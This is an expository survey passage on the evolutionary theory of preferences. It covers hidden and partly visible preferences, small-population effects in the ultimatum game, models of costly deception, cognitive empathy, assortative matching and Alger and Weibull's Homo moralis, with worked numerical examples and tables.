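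In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, people reproduced in proportion to their material payoff, and children inherited their parent's weight apart from occasional random mutations. When *T* was 5, cooperation evolved if *R* was above 4, the same threshold above which conditional cooperators become possible when *P* is 1 and *S* is 0. Altruists received more cooperation than selfish people did, because conditional cooperators didn't cooperate with selfish people. Several personalities coexisted, both when anyone could meet anyone and when the population had a fixed structure.

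These cooperators would fail the test of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya. The person with a weight of 0.15 cooperates with anyone who is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. A mutant who cooperated with her 60 per cent of the time would earn 4.7, more than the 4.5 that conditional cooperators earn from each other. But conditional cooperation lasts when preferences are limited to altruistic weights, because such mutants hardly ever arise. Only someone with a weight of exactly 0.1 would randomise against a sure cooperator.

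The same restriction can also prevent cooperation. With payoffs of 2, 0, 4 and 1, the threshold altruism weights are 0.5 for cooperating with a cooperator and 0.25 for cooperating with a defector. Anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector, so selfish newcomers can exploit them. Because no weight makes someone cooperate only with cooperators, mutual cooperation cannot last, although it is stable when any preference can arise. This prisoner's dilemma is an exception to Salahshour and Couzin's conclusion that evolved altruism solves the strategic problems of all games with two players and two actions by making people see them as coordination games.

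## Does selfishness win when preferences are hidden?

Altruism, spite and bullying gave people an advantage in the earlier models because others saw the preference and adjusted to it. If nobody can see preferences, people can respond only to what they expect from an average stranger, and one mutant in a very large population does not change that average. She faces the same mix of choices as a selfish person, who already does as well as possible against it.

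In Bester and Güth's effort model with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, selfish people earn 0.444 from each other. An altruist who puts a weight of one third on her partner's payoff earns 0.446 among them if they can see her altruism. If it is hidden, they keep their effort at 0.667 while she works harder, and she earns only 0.441, so altruism cannot enter. It also cannot last in a population of these altruists, where everybody earns 0.469, because a selfish newcomer who works less earns 0.473. Her partners don't know that they should cut back. Selfishness spreads until everyone earns 0.444.

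Güth and Peleg show that, in general, selfishness can be stable only if the other player's action does not affect a selfish player's payoff or does not respond to her preferences, because a slight change in her own action barely lowers her payoff. When preferences are hidden, the other player cannot respond to them, so the second condition holds. Earlier writers had treated this as obvious, but Güth and Peleg thought it needed a proof in which people hold explicit beliefs about one another's preferences, and they gave one for a limited class of beliefs.

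### What happens in large populations

Ely and Yilankaya (1997), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, allowed people to have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. They found that when selection is based on material payoffs, play in the population as a whole must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. If some people chose an action that earned less than another, mutants who preferred the better action would outperform them.

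The result applies to the population's overall mix of choices, not to each person's. In the earlier hawk-dove game, each person plays hawk two thirds of the time in the only equilibrium where everyone plays alike. Selfish people playing this way produce the same overall mix as a population of two thirds committed hawks and one third committed doves. Everyone's average payoff is two thirds in both populations.

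With weak extra assumptions about how evolution works, Ely and Yilankaya could also rule out every Nash equilibrium that is not perfect. A perfect equilibrium still makes sense if people occasionally choose the wrong action. In the trust game from the first section, suppose no first mover trusts and half the second movers would reward trust. This is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing her own choice. But it is not perfect, because if a first mover trusts by mistake, a second mover earns more by exploiting her than by rewarding her.

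Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya reached a matching result for two-person games with a finite set of actions. When preferences are hidden, stable play must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, and every strict equilibrium is stable. A mutant who departs from a strict equilibrium earns less against the residents, who are nearly everyone she meets. A population can therefore settle on either action in the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection is stable. The secret handshake that broke up inefficient outcomes fails when preferences are hidden, because mutants cannot recognise one another.

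Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, tracked how the mix of preferences changes over time, assuming only that types with higher material payoffs grow faster. In their model, society forms many small groups that play the same game. With hidden preferences, selfishness takes over from any starting mix in a large set of games. In nearly all standard games, selfishness at least recovers from a small disturbance, provided the number of groups is large. They suggest this could explain why selfish preferences are common.

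These results also assume that people have correct beliefs about how others behave. Gamba's hidden altruists survived among selfish people whose beliefs were too pessimistic. A second assumption is that rare types meet their own kind no more often than they would by chance.

### Selection on behaviour

Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show which behaviour survives selection, but not which motives. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 4 and 1, suppose everyone defects. Some people defect because they are selfish, some because they are spiteful, and some because they like to match their partner. All of them earn 1, so selection doesn't change their shares. It would do so only if the matchers became common enough to start cooperating with strangers, because they would then earn less than the defectors.

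This is why Alger and Weibull claim only that Homo oeconomicus is stable against types that behave differently from it. An economist who observed the defectors could predict their play by assuming selfishness, but could not conclude from the theorem that they were selfish.

If only behaviour matters, modelling preferences may add nothing. *Smart Transformations* (2015) calls the indirect approach with hidden preferences another way of describing evolution that "leads to no new results". Under one definition of stability, an outcome is stable when preferences are hidden if and only if it is neutrally stable as an inherited strategy, which means that no rare mutant strategy earns more.

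Under other definitions the two can differ when people mix their actions. Tu and Juang show that populations of selfish people can sustain a Nash equilibrium if players use all their actions in it, if it is strict, or if it is the game's only equilibrium. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, for example, selfish residents who adapt can sustain the equilibrium in which people play A one third of the time, but residents who inherit that mixture as a fixed habit cannot. The difference is larger in small populations.

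### Small populations

If a mutant is the only one of her type among *N* people who all meet each other, she meets only residents, while each resident meets her once in *N* − 1 meetings. In a large population this difference disappears, but in a small one it rewards people who harm their partners.

Suppose that in every meeting the mutant does something that lowers her own payoff by *x* and her partner's by *y*. Her average payoff falls by *x*, and each resident's average falls by *y*/(*N* − 1). If *y* is more than *N* − 1 times *x*, she ends up with a higher average than the residents, even though her own payoff has fallen and nobody has responded to her preferences. Schaffer published a similar result for inherited strategies in 1988.

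Huck and Oechssler used this effect to explain why people in laboratory experiments often reject low offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing, so a selfish responder would accept any positive offer. In Huck and Oechssler's simplified version, the sum is 2, and the proposer can offer either an equal split or a small amount, say 0.1. Some people, the accepters, care only about money, while others, the rejecters, get enough satisfaction from refusing an unfair offer to give up the 0.1. Nobody can see anyone else's type, but everyone knows how many people there are of each type.

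A responder who rejects the unfair offer loses 0.1, and the proposer loses 1.9. By the rule above, a lone rejecter earns more than the accepters if 1.9 is greater than 0.1 × (*N* − 1), which is true when the population has fewer than 20 members. More generally, the population must be smaller than 2 divided by the unfair offer. The table gives average payoffs per game in a population of ten, where everyone plays everyone else once in each role.

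| Number of rejecters | Offers | Accepters earn | Rejecters earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All unfair | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 4 | All unfair | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Fair from accepters, unfair from rejecters | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 6 or more | All fair | 1 | 1 |

Rejecters earn more than accepters at every stage until all offers become fair, although everyone's earnings fall while the first few rejecters spread. Rejecters don't care about being fair to others, so they make unfair offers themselves when the risk of rejection is low enough. When there are five of each type, a rejecter knows that five of the nine people she might meet are accepters, and she finds an unfair offer worth the risk. For an accepter, only four of the nine are accepters, so he makes a fair offer. Once there are six rejecters, everyone makes fair offers, so nobody has anything to reject and both types earn the same. A taste for rejecting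 unfair offers therefore spreads without taking over completely.

The population as a whole can be large. Huck and Oechssler also divide a population of any size into groups that split when they reach a maximum size, and allow rare mutations that change a person's type or group. If the maximum is below the threshold, people make fair offers almost all the time in the long run, whatever the starting point. One rejecter is enough to turn a group of accepters towards fair offers, but undoing the change takes at least two mutations. If groups can grow beyond the threshold, groups with fair offers and groups of accepters who make unfair offers can both persist.

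Groups can be large only if the unfair offer is very low. If the offer is 0.01, the preference for rejecting it can evolve in groups of up to 199 people. If it is 0.4, a fifth of the total, groups must have fewer than five members. Yet Huck and Oechssler cite experiments in which responders rejected more than half of all offers below a quarter of the total. Their model explains the refusal of near-worthless offers better than the refusal of a fifth. They argue that people who acquired the preference in small groups will keep acting on it when it no longer benefits them, but the model does not show that the preference would have evolved for offers of a fifth.

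When people inherit strategies instead of preferences, the result is the opposite. Suppose everyone makes fair offers and rejects unfair ones. People who accept every offer can then enter the population and do as well as everyone else, because there are no unfair offers to reject. Once they are common, people who make unfair offers do better than anyone else, and the population moves to unfair offers that nobody rejects. People who reject unfair offers can still spread from there in a small group, but proposers cannot respond to them, so fair offers return only if a second mutant happens to make them. When people inherit preferences, proposers notice the rejecters and change their offers.

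Selfishness regains its advantage as the population grows. Alger and Weibull report that Ok and Vega-Redondo studied games with continuous and strictly concave payoffs and found that, above some population size, Homo oeconomicus is stable against types that behave differently. Strictly concave means that each further increase in an action adds less to the player's payoff, as with effort in Bester and Güth's model.

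How large a population must be for selfishness to win depends on the rival preference. In the example of the two competing firms, selfish owners each produced 0.4. Suppose hidden spite makes one owner produce 0.41 instead. If owners meet in pairs, she earns more than the others in a population of 11 but less in a population of 31. Milder spite, which makes her produce 0.401, still earns her more than the others in a population of 31, but only by about six millionths of a point. As her extra output shrinks, the harm to her partners falls in proportion to it, while her own loss falls with its square. In any finite population, sufficiently mild spite therefore gives her an advantage. In a large one, it must be so mild that she behaves almost the same as a selfish person.

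### When preferences are sometimes visible

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied the cases between full visibility and none. In their model, each player sees her partner's preferences with probability *p*, whether or not the partner sees hers. Otherwise she learns nothing about them, and she knows this.

Even a very small *p* can upset an equilibrium that is stable when preferences are fully hidden. Suppose two players earn 6 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A earns nothing and the other earns 5. Residents always choose B. Mutants choose A only when they see that their partner is another mutant, and otherwise choose B. They therefore earn 2 from residents, as residents do from each other. In a meeting between two mutants, each chooses A with probability *p*, so each earns on average

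6*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(1 − *p*)² = 2 + *p* + 3*p*².

Mutants earn more than 2 from each other whenever *p*, the chance that people see a partner's type, is above zero. If people see it in one meeting in ten, mutants earn 2.13 from each other, and the equilibrium in which everyone plays B is not stable.

The handshake works at such low visibility because even a one-sided attempt raises the pair's total payoff. When only one of the two mutants recognises the other, she gets nothing and her partner gets 5, whereas they would have earned 4 in total by both choosing B. Each mutant is equally likely to be on either side of such a meeting, so both gain on average. In the simpler coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, a one-sided attempt earns both players nothing, so the handshake benefits the mutants only if *p* is more than two thirds.

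The mutants also need an unusually strong wish to coordinate on A. When *p* is 0.1, a mutant who recognises another knows that her partner will choose A only one time in ten. She therefore chooses A only if she values the outcome where both choose it at more than 23, instead of 6. The argument does not require the exact indifference that some earlier proofs relied on, but a mutation this strong may be rare.

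Tu and Juang found a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the material game, is unstable if players have any chance of seeing each other's preferences. The same is true of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player independently sees the other's preferences with probability *p*. Mutants who cooperate only when they recognise another mutant then earn an average of 1 + 2*p* − *p*² among themselves, which exceeds the residents' 1 whenever *p* is above zero.

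Universal cooperation does not replace universal defection, because it is unstable for every *p* below 1. Residents who tolerate a slight risk of defection can be exploited, just as when preferences were fully visible. Careful cooperators, who tolerate no risk, now sometimes meet partners whose type they cannot see. They cannot be sure that these partners will cooperate once even a few defectors have entered the population, so they defect against them. With these payoffs, neither universal cooperation nor universal defection is stable for any *p* between 0 and 1.

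Tu and Juang prove that in two-player games, an outcome that is both efficient and a strict equilibrium is stable no matter how visible preferences are. This includes the population in which everyone plays A and earns 6. They also find that when preferences are almost always hidden, an outcome in which people do not mix their actions is stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium.

The instability of the worse equilibrium depends on signals that are rare but never wrong. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, proves that every strict equilibrium is stable when signals are almost uninformative, however often people receive them. An earlier draft, *A Note on The Evolution of Preferences* (2015), traces Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's result to the assumption that nobody mistakes one preference for another.

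Mistakes matter because rare mutants mostly meet residents. Suppose that in the game with payoffs 6, 0, 5 and 2, a mutant always gets a signal about her partner, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. If one person in 10,000 is a mutant, about 99 per cent of the partners who look like mutants are residents. Each time she chooses A with one of them, she earns nothing instead of 2. Overall she earns about 1.98, less than the residents' 2. But mutants would earn more than residents once they made up about half a per cent of the population, a share that chance might produce in a small community. If the signal were right only 60 per cent of the time, they would need to make up more than 62 per cent. The noisier the signal, the more mutants it takes to upset the worse equilibrium. This is consistent with Norman's result that biases towards the worse equilibrium are not stable when signals are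 accurate enough.

When people can adjust their actions by small amounts, occasional visibility has only a slight effect. Heifetz and colleagues considered populations in which people know each other's preferences in some meetings and not in others. In the effort model with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the stable weight on a partner's payoff is one third if preferences are always visible, about 0.15 if they are visible in half of all meetings, and about 0.03 if they are visible in a tenth. The weight falls because an altruist bears the burden of her extra effort in every meeting, but her partner responds to her altruism only when he knows her preferences.

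## Can visible preferences survive imitation and deception?

Visible guilt is an advantage in the trust game because first movers trust people who show it. But an exploiter who looks like a guilt-prone person would be trusted too, and would earn 3 where the guilt-prone person earns 2. Such mimics would spread until they made up half of the people who look guilt-prone. First movers would then stop trusting people who look that way, and visible guilt would bring no more trust than hidden guilt.

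Larry Samuelson raised this objection in 2001, in his introduction to a set of articles on the evolution of preferences. In *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics* (2004), he argued in general terms that if a population's preferences differ from its material payoffs, someone can gain by showing the outward signs of those preferences while wanting only the material payoff. In a 2011 survey, Samuelson and Arthur Robson added that these signs, such as tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, are also products of evolution. Animals often mimic one another, and some people get ahead by misleading others about their feelings. Robson and Samuelson considered the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete without a single model of how preferences, signs and reactions to signs all evolve.

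### Signs that are hard to fake

Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, had already suggested why some signs might stay reliable. He pointed out that a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage where people need to be trusted. In his model the signs are noisy, scrutinizing them lowers a person's payoff, and honest and dishonest people coexist.

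The trust game shows how noise alone can produce this mixture. Suppose guilt-prone people look honest in 90 per cent of meetings and exploiters in 30 per cent. If first movers trust only people who look honest, guilt-prone second movers earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 on average and exploiters earn 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6, so guilt spreads. Once more than 87.5 per cent of people are guilt-prone, even someone who looks dishonest is probably guilt-prone, so first movers trust everybody, and exploiters earn 3 while guilt-prone people earn 2. The population therefore settles with one exploiter in eight. If fewer than a quarter of people are guilt-prone at the start, first movers do not trust even those who look honest. The cost of checking strangers had a similar effect in the first section.

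This defence works only while faking is difficult. With these payoffs, guilt spreads only if exploiters look honest less than half as often as guilt-prone people do. Each percentage point an exploiter adds to her chance of looking honest raises her payoff as a second mover by 0.02, so selection favours better fakers. Unless faking carries a penalty, the sign eventually stops being informative.

People could also prove their motives with a costly signal, such as a generous gift. A signal that costs everyone the same cannot work in a single round of the trust game. Being trusted is worth 2 to an exploiter and only 1 to a guilt-prone person, so any gift worth giving for a guilt-prone person is also worth giving for an exploiter. Such a signal can work if the partnership lasts. Over five rounds with the same first mover, a guilt-prone second mover gains 5 from being trusted, while an exploiter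 gains 2 in the first round and nothing after that. A gift costing 3 is then worthwhile only for the guilt-prone person. Ed Hopkins explained in 2014 why costly signals of altruism may be especially valuable to people who have a theory of mind, meaning that they can work out what others want.

### Putting a price on deception

In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin model the ability to fake preferences as something that reduces fitness. Each person inherits a utility function and a level of cognitive ability, which is a whole number starting at 1. Level 1 does not reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it by more than the level below. People meet at random in a very large population.

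When two people of different levels meet, the one with the higher level deceives the other with some probability. A successful deceiver sees her partner's preferences and can make him believe anything about what she will do. He then does what is best by his own preferences, given that false belief. If the deception fails, or if the two are at the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium.

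Whether an efficient outcome survives depends on two numbers. The first is the most that someone can gain by cheating a partner who plays the efficient action. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 4 and 1, a person who defects on a cooperator earns 4 instead of 2, so the gain is 2. The second is the effective cost of deception, which is the smallest ratio of a higher level's cost to its chance of deceiving someone at level 1.

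| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving someone at level 1 | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 50% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 100% | 3.0 |

Heller and Mohlin prove that an efficient outcome in which everyone plays the same action is stable exactly when the gain from cheating is no greater than the effective cost of deception. Their proof requires a punishment action, which keeps the other player below the efficient payoff whatever he does. Defection does this in the prisoner's dilemma, since nobody can earn more than 1 against a defector. Here the gain from cheating is 2 and the effective cost is 1.8, so mutual cooperation is not stable. If level 3 cost 1.2 instead of 0.9, the effective cost would be 2.4 and cooperation would be stable.

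The residents in the proof are the careful cooperators described earlier, who cooperate only with someone certain to cooperate. A level-3 newcomer deceives them half the time, and then she defects and earns 4. When the deception fails, she cooperates and earns 2. Her average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.9 = 2.1, slightly more than the residents' 2.

Samuelson's mimic, who is selfish underneath, would do worse. When her deception fails, her partner sees that she is selfish and defects, so she averages 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 = 1.6. The more dangerous newcomer cooperates when her partner can see through her and cheats when he cannot. Heller and Mohlin make her willing to do both by assuming that she is indifferent between all outcomes, the same convenient assumption that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya made. If newcomers were not indifferent, cooperation could survive at a lower cost of deception than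 the theorem requires.

In the trust game the gain from cheating is smaller. A second mover who exploits trust earns 3 instead of 2, but she moves second only half the time, so the gain averages 0.5 per meeting. Universal trust and reward is therefore stable as long as the effective cost of deception is at least 0.5. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, nobody gains by departing from A when others play A, so that outcome is stable however low the cost is.

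### Why deception does not protect inefficient outcomes

Heller and Mohlin find that, in most games, a population cannot remain stable in an inefficient state where the clever exploit the naive, even when deception is easy. A state is efficient if the pair's total payoff is as high as possible. Their theorem covers generic games, in which no two different outcomes give a player the same payoff or give the pair the same total.

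The argument begins with the cleverest people in the population. If they play inefficiently with each other, equally clever mutants can outdo them with the secret handshake. A similar argument then applies to each lower level of cleverness. Two types that both play efficiently with their own kind must also play efficiently with each other. Otherwise, whichever type became slightly more common would earn more and spread further, making the mixture unstable.

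In a stable population, everyone plays the same efficient action with everyone else. Cleverness then brings no benefit, and anyone who gave up fitness for it would do worse than a level-1 person playing the same action. Everyone therefore ends up at level 1, and nobody deceives anybody. The possibility of deception matters only because it determines whether the efficient outcome can last.

If the gain from cheating exceeds the effective cost of deception, a generic game has no stable population. The prisoner's dilemma above is not generic, because a cheat and her victim earn 4 between them, the same total as two cooperators. If the cheat earned 3.9, the theorem would apply, and no population would be stable because the gain from cheating would be 1.9, still above the effective cost of 1.8. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such a population would cycle forever. Nearly everyone would be naive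 and cooperative for a while, then cleverer people would spread and play would become inefficient, until naive cooperators returned.

*Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports cycles of this general kind in a different model. People play a prisoner's dilemma in which they can send signals, and their behaviour, preferences and signals evolve together, much as Robson and Samuelson had asked. Cooperation persists under mild conditions, but in repeating cycles, and people continue to differ in their preferences, behaviour and signals.

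### How much still rests on perfect sight

Heller and Mohlin's model explains when clever people can hide their preferences from less clever ones. It assumes, without explaining why, that people of equal ability see each other's preferences perfectly, and the results depend on this assumption. The results would stay much the same, however, if people had a small enough chance of deceiving an equal or someone cleverer.

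Failing to see preferences undermines cooperation more than deception does. If people sometimes cannot see each other's preferences even when nobody is deceiving them, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable, for the reason given in the previous section. This is true however much fitness people lose by deceiving others, so increasing that loss can stabilize cooperation only if honest people always see each other's preferences.

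Another strong assumption, which works against cooperation, is that a deceiver can persuade her victim that she will do something nobody in the population has ever done, without ever making him suspicious. Heller and Mohlin defend this by supposing that every deceiver tells a different story, so nobody hears the same one often enough to learn it is false. They expect that the stable outcomes would remain stable if deception were weaker. They suggest that a better model would give each type a recognisable signal, let clever people copy the signals of others, and let everyone judge correctly how far to trust a signal.

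### Populations where cheats and victims coexist

Two changes to the model allow people of different abilities to live together permanently. One is plastic preferences, which depend on the partner's type. These also allow the residents to be clever. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above everyone is at level 2, cooperates with their own type and defects against all others. Suppose also that level 3 deceives them only 10 per cent of the time and level 4 always does. Moving up to level 3 takes another 0.4 off a person's payoff and adds at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per meeting, and moving up to level 4 takes off another 2.5 and adds at most 2. Both moves lower the payoff overall, so cooperation is stable although it was not at level 1. The residents' ability protects them by helping them detect deception. Without plastic preferences, level-1 people who always cooperated would spread among them,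 because they would get the same cooperation without the payoff loss that comes with level 2.

Plastic preferences can also sustain a mixture of cheats and victims in some hawk-dove games. Suppose two doves earn 1 each, two hawks earn nothing, and a hawk who meets a dove earns 2 while the dove earns 0.5. Everyone wants to play dove with their own type and hawk with anyone else. Reaching level 2 lowers a person's payoff by 0.8, reaching level 3 lowers it by 1.6, and a higher level always deceives a lower one. When a level-2 person meets a level-1 person, she passes for his type, so he plays dove while she plays hawk. The population settles at 60 per cent level 1 and 40 per cent level 2. Both levels then earn 0.8 after the deduction, less than the 1 everyone would earn if nobody had learned to cheat.

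The other change is to the game. In rock-paper-scissors a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the two players' payoffs always sum to zero and the theorem about generic games doesn't apply. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population in which everybody is selfish but abilities differ. A cleverer player convinces a less clever one to play rock, and plays paper. Equally clever players choose at random. If ability levels 2, 3 and 4 reduce a player's payoff by 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, a balanced population looks like this.

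| Level | Share of population | Average winnings | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

Nobody gains by reaching level 4, because winning every game against these residents would add 1 to a player's payoff, while reaching that level would subtract 2.4. If everyone had stayed at level 1, they would all have earned zero. This mixture is fragile, because small changes to the payoffs would make the game generic and the construction would fail. Heller and Mohlin suggest that real differences in cognitive ability may persist because people play many games, only some of which reward outwitting others.

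### Is it worth reading other people?

So far, people have borne a cost to hide their preferences, but reading other people's preferences may also take effort. *Cognitive Empathy in Conflict Situations* (Gauer and Kuzmics, 2016) studies this effort while holding the distribution of preferences fixed. Each of two players can secretly learn what the other wants at a small cost. The games are pure conflicts, meaning that for any pair of preferences, both players randomize over all their actions in the only Nash equilibrium. Gauer and Kuzmics prove that when the cost is small but positive, each player learns the other's preferences with a probability that stays bounded away from both 0 and 1, even as the cost approaches zero. The result requires that the other player's preferences can vary.

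One of their examples is a penalty kick in football. Suppose the kicker earns 1 for scoring, which happens whenever the two players choose different sides, and the goalkeeper earns 1 for a save. Half of all goalkeepers have a bruised left side, which makes jumping to the right worth an extra 0.2 to them.

If no kicker found out whether the goalkeeper was bruised, bruised goalkeepers would always jump right and the others always left. A kicker who did find out would then always score, so the information would be well worth a small cost. If every kicker found out, each goalkeeper would have to jump unpredictably, and the information would be useless. With a cost of 0.01, 10 per cent of kickers find out in equilibrium. Bruised goalkeepers jump right 51 per cent of the time, so informed kickers score just often enough to recover the cost. Halving the cost brings the goalkeepers closer to 50 per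 cent, but the share of informed kickers stays at 10 per cent.

Gauer and Kuzmics prefer an evolutionary reading of the model, in which selection gives only some people the ability to understand others. This result is specific to conflicts, since everyone acquires the ability in their example of another kind of game.

Cooperators who check their partners' preferences in the prisoner's dilemma also face a problem if checking lowers their fitness. When everyone cooperates, checking reveals nothing useful, so people who cooperate without checking do better and spread. Defectors can then exploit them. Heller and Mohlin's cooperators avoid this problem only because even people at level 1 can read their equals' preferences without losing fitness.

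## What changes when people tend to meet others like themselves?

Nearly every result so far assumes uniform random matching, under which a rare type almost never meets its own kind. Real encounters are seldom that random. If a new preference appears in one person and she passes it on, her children will deal with each other as siblings, and some of her grandchildren as cousins. Neighbours often descend from the same families, and people who went to the same school often learned the same values. As Alger and Weibull point out, people with a rare trait may therefore meet each other quite often without knowing it. This matters most when preferences are hidden, because a type can still gain from meeting its own kind even though nobody can respond to its preferences.

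### Measuring how often like meets like

Theorists measure this tendency with the index of assortativity, written σ, which the economist Ted Bergstrom introduced in 2003. It is the limit, as mutants become very rare, of the probability that a resident's partner is a resident minus the probability that a mutant's partner is a resident. The index is 0 under uniform random matching and 1 if each type meets only itself. When mutants are very rare, a mutant meets another mutant with probability of about σ, while residents almost always meet residents. If σ is one half and 1 per cent of people are mutants, a mutant's partner is another mutant 50.5 per cent of the time, and a resident's partner is a mutant only 0.5 per cent of the time.

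In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) work out σ for siblings. Each child copies the preferences of one parent, chosen at random, and parents pair up regardless of preferences. Suppose 10 per cent of adults are mutants. A mutant child has at least one mutant parent. The other parent is a resident 90 per cent of the time, and the sibling copies that parent half the time, so the sibling is a resident in 45 per cent of cases. A resident child's sibling is a resident in 95 per cent of cases. The difference between these two probabilities is one half however common the mutants are, so σ is one half.

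The same method gives values for other relationships.

| Who interacts | σ |
|---|---|
| Full siblings who each copy a parent | 0.5 |
| Half-siblings who each copy a parent | 0.25 |
| Siblings who each copy a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise a random adult | 0.32 |
| Business partners who learned their values at school, if 30 per cent of graduates team up with a schoolmate | 0.3 |

Migration lowers σ. Suppose young men learn in their native village how to behave on a hunt, and a fifth of them then move to another village before joining a two-man team. A man with rare values shares them with his teammate only if both have stayed at home, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In these examples σ depends on upbringing and movement, and nobody looks for a partner with the same preferences. The next section covers people who choose their partners.

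### Why siblings might act on a moral rule

Bergstrom (1993), in *On the Evolution of Altruistic Ethical Rules for Siblings*, studied pairs of siblings who inherit a fixed way of treating each other. He began with a species in which mothers reproduce alone and have daughters who are copies of themselves. Two sisters always act alike, so the most successful action is the one that earns most when both take it. Natural selection therefore makes sisters behave as if they followed Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act.

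With two parents the result is weaker. Suppose everyone plays *y* with their siblings and a rare gene makes its carriers play *x* instead. If the gene is dominant, meaning that one copy is enough to change behaviour, half of a carrier's siblings play *x* too. A carrier then earns ½π(*x*, *x*) + ½π(*x*, *y*) on average, where π(*x*, *y*) is again the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*. A population can resist every such gene only if choosing *x* = *y* maximizes this average. Siblings will therefore act as if each expected the other to imitate her with probability one half, a rule that Bergstrom called semi-Kantian.

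Recessive genes change behaviour only in children who inherit a copy from each parent. While the gene is rare, nearly all such children have two parents who each carry one hidden copy. Only a quarter of the children in these families show the trait, but half of them carry one hidden copy. The gene therefore also gains when a child who shows the trait helps a sibling who does not. In this case a stable action *y* has to be the best choice of *x* for the payoff

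⅗π(*x*, *y*) + ⅕π(*x*, *x*) + ⅕π(*y*, *x*),

where the last term is the sibling's own payoff.

A population that resists dominant mutants may still be invaded by recessive ones, as the 1995 published version of Bergstrom's article stresses. Suppose that siblings either always cooperate or always defect. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 0.5 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. If everyone cooperates, carriers of a dominant gene for defection earn an average of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, which is less than 3, so the gene dies out. The measure for a recessive gene weights the payoffs differently, giving 0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.1, which is more than 3, so a recessive gene for defection spreads.

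The biologist William Hamilton had argued in 1964 that selection leads animals to value a relative's success in proportion to how closely they are related, which for siblings means half as much as their own. Bergstrom showed that this rule and the semi-Kantian rule lead to the same choice when the effect of one sibling's action does not depend on what the other does. In the example the effect does depend on the other's action, and the rules lead to different choices. With a cooperative sibling, a follower of Hamilton's rule counts 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5 for cooperating and 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 for defecting, so she defects, while a follower of the semi-Kantian rule cooperates.

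### Homo moralis

Bergstrom's siblings inherit actions. In the version of their article published a year later, Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would last if people inherited preferences instead, could not see each other's, and could have any continuous utility function. They did not set out to find a moral preference. The answer that came out of the mathematics was a utility function that economists had not studied before,

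*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

Alger and Weibull describe a person whose utility has two parts. The first is what she earns, given what her partner does, and the second is what she would earn if her partner did the same as she does. They call her Homo moralis, and they call the weight κ on the second part, which runs from 0 to 1, her degree of morality. With κ at 0 she is Homo oeconomicus. With κ at 1 she is Homo kantiensis, who always does what would be best if both people did it. She values the second part even though she knows that her partner will not copy her.

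Alger and Weibull proved that Homo moralis with κ equal to σ is evolutionarily stable against all behaviourally distinct types, and that those types are unstable. As before, a type is behaviourally distinct if it never does anything a resident might have done in its place. The theorem assumes a very large population in which preferences are hidden and people play a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Payoffs must change continuously with people's actions, and the range of possible actions must be bounded and have no gaps. Mixing between two actions counts as filling the gap between them.

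The proof rests on one observation. Suppose the residents all choose *x* and a few mutants choose *z*. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so she earns

(1 − σ)π(*z*, *x*) + σπ(*z*, *z*).

This sum is the utility function of Homo moralis with κ = σ. Residents with that utility function already choose the action that maximises it, so a mutant can at best copy them and tie. Any behaviourally distinct mutant earns strictly less. By continuity, she still earns less when mutants are few but not vanishingly rare, even if their arrival slightly shifts the residents' behaviour.

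If the residents behave in some other way, a rare mutant could earn more than they do by taking a certain action. Any preference can arise, including one for always taking that action, so a mutant with that preference can invade. The 2012 version proves this part for residents whose preferences lead to only one way of playing among themselves.

In Bester and Güth's effort game, for example, the payoff is (1 − *x*)*x* + 0.5*xy*. When everyone has the same κ, each person chooses an effort of 1/(1.5 − 0.5κ). Suppose σ is one half, as it is for siblings.

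| Residents' κ | Residents' effort | Residents earn | A rare mutant's best effort | That mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.778 | 0.454 |
| ½ | 0.800 | 0.480 | 0.800 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.521 |

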